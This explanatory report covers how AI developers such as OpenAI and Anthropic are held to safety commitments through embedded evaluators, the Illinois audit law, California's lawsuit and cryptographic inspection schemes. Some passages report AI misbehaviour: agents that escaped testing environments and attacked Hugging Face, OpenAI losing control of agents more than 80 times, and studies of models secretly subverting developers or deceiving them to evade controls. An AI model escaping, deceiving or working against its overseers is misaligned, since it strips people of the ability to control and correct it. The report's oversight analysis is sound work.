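| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; interviews only with approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
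| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for what it does. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities, test saved versions of the model and read the monitoring records. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

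Apollo's agreement is the most precise about what the evaluators will test. Six Apollo researchers will assess four claims by OpenAI: that its training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove each claim, so they are much easier to check than a general promise to develop AI safely. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

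OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same principle applies to redactions in Apollo's reports. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

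Transluce has less freedom to publish, which matters because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. METR found Anthropic's acceleration partly by looking at such models. If Transluce found that OpenAI had tested an internal model poorly, OpenAI would learn this but the public would not. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

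### Interviews and attestation

Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them, NPR reports.

Suppose 5 out of 100 relevant employees know about a problem, and an evaluator interviews 20. If the evaluator picks them at random, it has about a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks all 20 and leaves those five out, the chance is zero. This can happen even if the company is honest, because it may choose the people who know a system best, and they may share the same mistaken assumptions about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

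Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Attestation is useful because an employee may misremember something or know only part of it, and because a formal statement makes the company answerable if the information is false. But the procedure also tells OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and the company may be able to work out who said it. Employees with bad news would therefore have more reason to stay silent than those with good news.

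Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more open on this point because employees can generally share information without special approval. Some may still hesitate to criticise their employer to people who work in the same office.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Not long before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether this was justified.

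The three researchers argue that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

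OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Developers are unlikely to let evaluators in if their own staff ignore the rules on confidential information. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators if they can't tell exactly what the rules allow. Mowshowitz warns of this effect.

If employees are not candid with evaluators, a developer could have less reason to keep its pledge. In the previous section's example, a developer with a one-in-four chance of exposure would keep its pledge only if it stood to lose 16 in reputation. If candid employees raised that chance to one in two, a loss of 8 would be enough. A clear written list of what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who stays within it, would help both sides.

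### How the agreements compare with Altman's pledge

Critics say OpenAI has not provided employee-like access. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluation team. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though he welcomes the work as a first step.

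OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

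This reply explains why the programme starts small but does not show that the programme meets the pledge. An employee can usually speak to colleagues without asking the company first. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but not for employee-like access.

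On 14 October, METR proposed more detailed conditions, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. It also said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

Anthropic's agreement comes close to this standard, except that the architecture is off limits. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets the condition on openness fairly well, since Apollo can report what it could not see and what OpenAI would not attest. The agreement fails the condition on private interviews because OpenAI controls whom Apollo meets.

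OpenAI had also published its own principles on 22 September. They centre on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the safety case's conditions and whether training rewarded deception. It also wanted them to test whether its safeguards could withstand attempts to get dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology.

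The November agreements cover part of this. Apollo will examine what training rewards, and Transluce will examine the alignment tests. The first phase focuses on models during training and internal use, so it mostly leaves out the safeguards that protect the public from misuse. If Mowshowitz is right, it also does not cover whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, which is the part closest to an ordinary audit.

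### How long publication can wait

OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This is reasonable for a security flaw, since an early report could help attackers. The developer could also use the time to hold back bad news, so the contract should set a maximum delay.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic one week after finishing work there, while the summary of the OpenAI monitoring pilot appeared 72 days after the pilot ended. Anthropic completed three training runs for unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A report published ten weeks after an evaluation ends may therefore describe a model that the company has already replaced internally.

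A contract could set different deadlines for different findings. For example, it might give the developer 60 days to fix a security flaw but require the evaluator's general conclusions to be published within two weeks. The public would learn early that the evaluator had found a serious problem, without learning how to exploit it.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic says its evaluators must have the necessary expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. They must also be independent, which means they own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

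METR largely meets the financial part of this test. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that developers usually charge for.

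Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because the company has ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR also came. Shared views could affect what an evaluator looks for, but METR's critical reports suggest that they haven't made it lenient.

METR's need for access may be a bigger problem. Donors can pay its salaries, but only a developer can give its researchers access. Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at 10, and expects a critical report to reduce its chance of getting it from 90 to 60 per cent. Publishing the report then lowers the expected value of that access from 9 to 6, even though the developer never pays the evaluator anything. An access agreement lasting several years would remove much of this pressure.

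Other evaluators have more direct financial ties. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for the first phase of its work, which includes simulated attacks and tests of safeguards. Anthropic says the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, unlike in Gujarat, where auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool.

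Goodfire's position is even more delicate. According to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to judge that company favorably, so it should disclose any such talks in its reports.

A cooling-off period, during which an evaluator's staff could not join the developer or one of its rivals, would give evaluators less reason to please a future employer. It would also make developers less worried that a departing evaluator would take their secrets to a competitor. But few people have the skills for this work, and a long ban might drive some of them away.

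Evaluators also have to be able to keep their promises of confidentiality. METR (2026) says it allows access only from approved devices and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. It also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

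### The two sets of terms side by side

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What binds the developer | Employee-like access; no veto; redactions only in agreed categories | Access to agreed models, data and staff; with Apollo, no redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What binds the evaluator | Binding agreements; separation from METR's other work | Agreed scope; for Apollo, approved interviewees and limits on publishing what they say |
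| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, often down to individual team members |
| Who pays | METR's donors, with free model access from developers | METR accepts no payment |
| Who may end it | Anthropic joined voluntarily and could probably stop | Most of the work consists of short pilots, and further work needs OpenAI's agreement |
| What a breach costs the developer | Mainly public criticism | Mainly public criticism |
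| What a breach costs the evaluator | Probably its access, and other developers' trust | Probably its access, and other developers' trust |

An evaluator faces a larger penalty for leaking a trade secret than a developer does for redacting too much. An evaluator that leaked one would probably never work inside a leading developer again. If a developer redacted too much, the evaluator could complain but could not publish the passage that would prove its point. If the developer replied that the redaction was proper, readers would have to decide whom to believe.

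An arbitrator could settle such disputes by reading the redacted passage in private. The developer could also post a bond and forfeit it if the arbitrator found a redaction outside the agreed categories. The bond would have to be larger the less often challenges succeeded. The arbitrator would need the same expertise and security as the evaluator, but would have to read only the disputed passages.

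A developer's right to end an agreement with its evaluators can undo all the other terms. If it can remove them at any time, it may do so just as they begin to find something serious, and the public may never learn what they were about to report. A short pilot avoids a sudden dismissal, but the developer can still decline to extend it. The contract could let evaluators finish any investigation already under way, with their access intact, and publish the result on the original terms.

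## Laws that require independent audits of AI developers

Audit laws bind AI developers even if they let their private agreements with evaluators lapse. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law that requires leading AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The audits begin a year later.

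### What the Illinois audit checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rules to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

From 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor once a year to check its compliance. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

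The framework covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Act also has a narrow definition of the incidents developers must report. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the catastrophic risk was materially higher.

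The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and audits. It must also describe any material deviation, explain the reason for it, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. It does not have to judge whether the developer's models are safe, so a developer that follows a weak framework can pass the audit.

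California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The law firm Akerman says neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

### How independent the auditor has to be

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

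The auditor also gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to work on company premises and keep information confidential, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

However, the developer still chooses the auditor. The ban on paying for a good result does not stop a developer from rehiring a lenient auditor the next year, so such an auditor can still expect more work, as in Gujarat's old system. Illinois did not adopt the random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Unlike Gujarat, it also does not limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

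The Act penalizes only the developer, though an auditor that files a careless report could still face claims under other laws. The auditor must name its staff and disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the results, so a careless auditor mainly risks its reputation.

Employees can help an auditor find what the documents leave out, but the Act does little to encourage this. It protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to the auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act still goes further than California's law, because large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

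### What the state and the public can see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The developer makes these redactions itself, and the copy it sends to the state is redacted too. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators may be able to obtain it later. But the Act doesn't provide for anyone to review the redactions when the report is published.

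Anthropic's private agreement with METR lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The Illinois auditor has no such right under the Act, and the developer's confidentiality rules might forbid the auditor to comment. The legislature could fix this by giving every auditor the right to publish a short statement on the redactions.

### Who must act and who may

The Act binds the developer much more tightly than it binds the people who enforce it.

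| | Must | May |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Follow its framework, hire an auditor each year, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Choose the auditor, redact the report, change the framework |
| Auditor | Assess compliance, describe material deviations, disclose its methods and conflicts | Decide what to examine, within accepted auditing standards |
| State emergency agency | Review developers' incident reports, publish a yearly report from 2029 | Fine a developer that has not registered |
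| Attorney General | Review developers' incident reports | Sue a developer for other violations |

Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of the framework and audit rules, and the office is not required to do so. The Act gives private groups no right to sue. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York also bars private suits, while California lets only its Attorney General seek civil penalties but does not bar private suits as explicitly.

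OpenAI disputed a watchdog group's accusation that it had violated California's new AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. A violation could have cost the company millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). But the group could only make the accusation, because a penalty would have required the Attorney General to bring a case.

This discretion can determine whether audits deter violations. In the running game, as the Gujarat case showed, even inspecting every release won't deter violations if the regulator punishes fewer than 4/9 of those it finds. An auditor can also miss violations, so the share it reports, multiplied by the share of reported violations that the state punishes, has to be at least 4/9. If both shares are two-thirds, the product is exactly 4/9, which is just enough to deter the developer. If both fall to 60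 per cent, the product is 0.36 and the developer violates every time, even though every release is audited.

The calculation also assumes that punishment is severe. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is less than 18 hours' revenue. If punishment left a violator with a payoff of −1 instead of −6, the auditor would have to report every violation and the state would have to punish every one. Lost customers, bad publicity or other lawsuits therefore have to add to the harm done by the fines.

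Two details of the Act should make enforcement more likely. The state must charge developers for the cost of administering the Act, which makes the emergency agency less dependent on yearly budget decisions. Penalties go into a fund connected with the Attorney General's office, which gives that office a reason to sue. The Attorney General has to bring a civil action, so a court decides whether the developer must pay, much like the independent decision-maker in the earlier proposal for bonds.

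### Weakening the framework before the audit

A developer that writes its own framework can avoid a violation by changing the rule first. Illinois does not prevent this, but it requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

A developer that drops a safety test from its framework on 1 March and releases a model on 2 March could wait until 31 March to publish the change. The public would get some warning, because the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments when it releases the model. The Act does not make clear whether the old published version still binds the developer until the change is published.

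As with a voluntary pledge, a developer in the game used as the running example would delete the rule whenever the resulting criticism lowered its payoff by less than the 4 it gained from the deletion, no matter how good the auditor was.

The Act requires a framework to cover all ten subjects, and it bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. But the framework only has to describe the developer's approach to each subject, so a short and undemanding description might be enough. If Anthropic used a separate, thinner document in Illinois, as it does in California, the auditor would check that document and not the company's voluntary policy.

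The EU's AI Act puts the main duties in the law itself, so a provider can't remove them by editing its own policy. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can still argue about how much testing is enough.

The EU's Act is weaker on inspections because it does not require a yearly outside audit of these models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, evaluating a model or appointing independent experts to evaluate it, but it does not have to use these powers. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than Illinois can impose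 for a single violation.

Illinois could get some of the same protection without writing a technical standard. It could require a notice period before a developer weakens its policy, like the one suggested earlier for Anthropic, or tell auditors to use the strictest version of the policy in force since the last audit.

A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois Act, but only if the state has found that the federal reporting and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Breaking the federal rules then counts as breaking the Act. The voluntary White House Accord probably would not qualify.

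### When better detection makes no difference

A government can also commit in advance by investing in ways to detect violations. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator that commits to a detection technology before a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches the firm, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator must then detect the new version from scratch. For example, a developer punished for one misleading safety claim might replace it with another.

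The model caps sanctions, and the firm may comply from the start, stop after the regulator first catches it, or keep redesigning its violation. More detection can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may handle more cases without reducing total harm.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a violation earns the firm 4 a month, a penalty costs it 6, and a redesign costs another 4. Each month the regulator detects the current version with probability d, so each version lasts 1/d months on average and earns 4/d. After being caught, the firm redesigns if the new version will earn more than 10, the combined cost of the redesign and the next penalty, so it redesigns when d is below 0.4. The first version needs no redesign, so it is worthwhile when d is below 2/3.

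| Monthly chance of detection | What the firm does | Months of violation | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Redesigns every time | 12 a year | 1.2 a year |
| 35% | Redesigns every time | 12 a year | 4.2 a year |
| 50% | Stops when caught | 2 in total | 1 in total |
| 70% | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Raising the detection rate from 10 to 35 per cent more than triples the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm, but raising it from 35 to 50 per cent nearly ends the problem. A legislature that judged the programme after its first increase in funding might conclude that detection doesn't work, and stop increasing funding just short of the level at which it would.

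The firm can also use AI to make redesigns cheaper, which raises the threshold. If a redesign costs 1 instead of 4, the firm keeps redesigning until the chance of detection reaches 57 per cent. A regulator that had paid for a 50 per cent chance would no longer deter the firm from redesigning.

Smaller penalties have a similar effect. If the penalty were 1 in the original example, the firm would redesign until the monthly chance of detection reached 80 per cent. Even if detection were certain, the firm would not comply from the start, because it would earn 4 in the first month and lose only 1.

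An annual audit works poorly against this kind of firm. Even if it caught every violation, a new version could run for up to 12 months and earn up to 48 before the firm had to pay 10 for the next penalty and redesign. This is another reason to use scheduled audits mainly for lasting failures.

Jin and colleagues also consider a regulator whose staff must review every case an AI system flags. When staff are scarce, false alarms matter as much as missed violations. Suppose the system scans 10,000 records, 50 of which contain violations. It finds 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other records, producing about 543 flags. If the staff can review only 100 of these, chosen at random, they will find about eight violations. If the system found every violation but raised as many false alarms, they would still find only about nine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5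 per cent instead would reduce the flags to about 95, so the staff could review them all and find 45 violations.

The model does not show how close any real regulator is to its threshold. Illinois relies on auditors hired by developers, incident reports and employees who come forward, and has not committed to a detection technology of its own.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorneys general can also enforce safety commitments through older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI.

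The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it closely monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its internal policies and continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It says OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

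OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the state wins on this point, breaking a public statement about safety will have worse consequences for a company, even when no law required the company to make it. That could also lead developers to say less, since a company is harder to sue for deception if it never promised something like constant monitoring. Laws like the one in Illinois reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish a framework.

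The case also shows that a commitment is hard to enforce without access to the evidence. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An Illinois auditor would have a right to see much more, even before anything had gone wrong, but Illinois itself would receive only the redacted report.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement as a separate violation by each defendant for each of a million customers, the total would be $5 billion. How much the penalties deter other developers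 will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices. The order could matter more than the fines because OpenAI would need the court's permission to change it, while the company can rewrite its own safety policy. The two sides could still settle on weaker terms before the court decides.

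Such a settlement might not end the matter, because the Attorney General does not have sole control over whether a court hears such claims. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law in the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the court for an order against all five companies.

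## Hardware and cryptography that hold both sides to their commitments

A court or an auditor often sees a developer's records only after the developer has had time to change them, and the developer has to trust that the monitor chose its inspections at random. Cryptography can largely solve both problems, and special hardware could also make some violations impossible. These tools replace the two sides' trust in each other with trust in something else, such as the company that made a chip.

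### Sealed values, zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves

A cryptographic commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the value from the commitment, and binding, meaning the person who made it cannot reveal a different value.

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, describe one method, the Pedersen scheme. To seal a message m, the owner picks a secret random number r and calculates

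c = gᵐ × hʳ

keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. Suppose g is 2, h is 3 and the prime is 23. Sealing the message 5 with r = 4 gives 32 × 81 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16. But the message 6 with r = 8 also leaves 16. In fact, every message from 0 to 10 gives 16 for exactly one r in the same range, so the seal reveals nothing about the message.

To cheat, the owner would have to find the r that fits a different message. Finding it is easy with a prime as small as 23, but no known method can do so in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the prime is hundreds of digits long. The receiver chooses h, because an owner who knew which power of g equals h could cheat easily. For a large file, the owner seals a short digital fingerprint instead of the whole file.

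A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) gives the example of a seller who has sealed a price of 6. A buyer offers 4, and the seller wants to prove that the price is at least 5 without disclosing it. In binary, 6 is 110 and 5 is 101, and the seller has sealed each digit of the price separately. For every 1 in 101, the seller has to show that the price has a 1 in the same place, or a 1 further left where 101 has a 0. For the first 1, the seller proves that the first digit of the price is 1. For the last 1, the seller proves that the second or third digit is 1, without revealing that it is the second.

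A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that runs a program so that even the computer's owner cannot read the program's data or alter the program. It also offers remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running and someone elsewhere can check the signature. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, warn that researchers have demonstrated attacks on enclaves, for example by observing patterns in how a program uses memory.

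Schlegel and Sun mainly want to use enclaves to commit to forgetting. A buyer who wants to inspect secret information before paying for it could have a program examine it in an enclave, which would delete the information if there was no sale. An AI auditor could similarly read a developer's unredacted records, return a verdict and forget the rest. This would ease the disputes over redactions, but only if people trusted the AI's judgement.

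### An inspection lottery that neither side can rig

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Manuel Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Neither trusts the other to report the result. A developer and a monitor face a similar problem if they want each release to have a 10 per cent chance of inspection, and they can solve it with sealed numbers.

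1. The developer seals its test logs and the model's weights, and gives the seals to the monitor.
2. The developer picks a number from 0 to 9 at random and seals it. The monitor does the same, and they exchange the seals.
3. Both open their numbers and add them together.
4. If the sum ends in 0, the developer opens the logs and the monitor checks them. Otherwise the logs stay sealed.

Suppose the monitor picks its number at random. If the developer's number is 7, the sum ends in 0 only if the monitor's number is 3, which has a one in ten chance. The chance is the same whatever number the developer picks. So if either side picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.

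The developer has to seal the logs first, or it could alter them after learning that an inspection was coming. For a different inspection rate, such as 4/9 of releases, each side would pick a number from 0 to 8, and the developer would open the logs if the sum left a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3 after division by 9. At a rate of 10 per cent, the developer would also have to post the bond of 31 calculated earlier.

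The lottery also lets the developer check that the monitor is keeping its promise, which counting visits cannot do reliably. The developer sees the result of every draw, so it notices the first inspection that the monitor skips.

The seals also have to resist copying. In the Pedersen scheme, anyone can multiply a seal by g to get a seal for the next number up, without knowing either number. A dishonest developer could do this to the monitor's seal and send back the result as its own. When the monitor opened its seal to show a 4, the developer could use that information to open its own as a 5. Two consecutive numbers always have an odd sum, so the monitor would never inspect. Ferreira and Weinberg avoid such attacks by using non-malleable seals. Alternatively, the developer can seal its number first and the monitor can reply with an unsealed one.

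One side always learns the result first, and it may then refuse to continue. Suppose a developer that has broken the rule sees that an inspection is coming and claims to have lost its number. If the penalty for refusing is 10, the developer ends up with 4 − 10 = −6 in one case out of ten and 4 in the others. It averages 3, so it still gains by violating. Refusing has to be at least as bad as being caught. With a bond of 31, a violator that is caught ends up with −37, which is 41 less than the 4 it would otherwise keep, so the penalty for refusing has to be at least 41. Ferreira and Weinberg cite mathematical results showing that protocols have unavoidable limits when participants can quit without a financial penalty. Such a penalty would also hit a developer that lost its number by accident, so developers should leave a backup of the number with someone else.

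The two sides could also agree on their numbers beforehand. Both have a reason to, since each loses 1 when a compliant developer is inspected. A third participant, such as a group representing the public, could keep them from fixing the result by adding a sealed number of its own. Canetti and colleagues note that the result is random as long as at least one participant picks its number at random.

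A seal cannot show that the logs were true when they were sealed. A developer that records a test it never ran can seal the false entry and open it later without trouble. One reason to seal the weights as well is that the monitor can then repeat some of the tests on exactly the same model and compare the scores with the logs, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

### Binding whoever runs the rules

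Economists have most closely studied cheating by the operator of a set of rules in the case of auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which gives everyone a reason to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose the bids are 5 and 10. The winner should pay 5, but the auctioneer can claim that the other bid was 9, and the winner cannot check.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even when it could break them without any single bidder noticing. No auction that maximises revenue and charges only the winner can have all three of these properties: being credible, being truthful and finishing in a single round of sealed bids. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid is credible and takes one round, but it isn't truthful, because bidders have a reason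 to bid less than the item is worth to them. An auction with rising prices is credible and truthful, but it can take many rounds.

A monitor that deals with each developer privately has the same opportunity to cheat. Suppose it promises to inspect one of ten developers, chosen at random, each month. It could inspect nobody and tell each developer that it had chosen another. What each developer saw would be consistent with an honest draw.

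In Ferreira and Weinberg's solution, all bidders seal their bids, and the auctioneer passes the sealed bids on to everyone before anyone opens a bid. The auctioneer can still enter fake bids. If the real bids are 5 and 10, it might seal fake bids of 9, 11 and 12, open only the 9 and pretend the other two bidders have disappeared. The winner then pays 9 instead of 5.

To prevent this, anyone who doesn't open a bid has to pay a fine to the winner. In this example, a fine of more than 2 for each unopened bid would cost the auctioneer more than the 4 it gained. A large enough fine always exists if very high valuations are sufficiently rare, but Ferreira and Weinberg prove that in some other cases no fine is large enough. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes a later design in which bidders put up collateral in advance, and the amount depends on the number of bidders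 and how their valuations vary.

Commitments are harder to make credible when the operator has private information. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if only the seller knows its own costs, even the best auction in which the winner pays its own bid is no longer credible. Similarly, rules that keep a monitor honest when everyone knows what an inspection costs might fail when only the monitor knows.

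Sometimes the operator has a good reason to keep part of the rules secret. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price.

Canetti and colleagues show how to do without the lawyer. The operator seals its rules and provides a zero-knowledge proof that they have certain properties. When it announces a result, it proves that the result follows from the sealed rules. If the rules involve chance, the proof also covers the random draw. Their simplest examples need so little computing power that a smartwatch could run them. Quantum computers could eventually break the seals in these examples, but cryptographers have developed alternatives that should resist quantum attacks.

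A monitor could use this method to combine a minimum inspection rate with its own judgement, as the section on Gujarat suggested. It would seal the formula that sets each developer's rate and prove that the rate never falls below 4/9. Developers would know that the minimum held without learning which signs of trouble the monitor looks for.

### Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

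Once the developer has sealed the weights, the monitor can confirm that it tested the sealed model. But most users reach a model through its provider's servers and see only the text it returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for a model with 70 billion parameters and runs one with 8 billion. Running the audited model without one of its safeguards is a subtler change, but it may matter more for safety.

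Outsiders can look for a substituted model by comparing answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, describes a test of whether answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the weights could have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a range of changes at a median rate of 77.4 per cent. Without the weights, an outsider can only compare the service's answers with its past ones, which can show that the model has changed but not whether it was ever the audited one.

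Honest providers also change settings that affect the text, such as how much randomness the model uses. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that tries to allow for this by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write under any ordinary setting. The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a provider sent 10 per cent of requests to another model, it detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

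Suppose one provider in seven makes such a substitution. At those rates, only about 63 per cent of the providers the test flags would be guilty. If a second, independent test flagged the same provider, the probability of guilt would rise to about 94 per cent. A single result is therefore a good reason to investigate, but is too weak to justify taking the provider's bond.

With AI agents, monitors can also compare which software tools a model chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) records a model's choices in set situations and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. In 630 comparisons between different model versions, the method detected every substitution.

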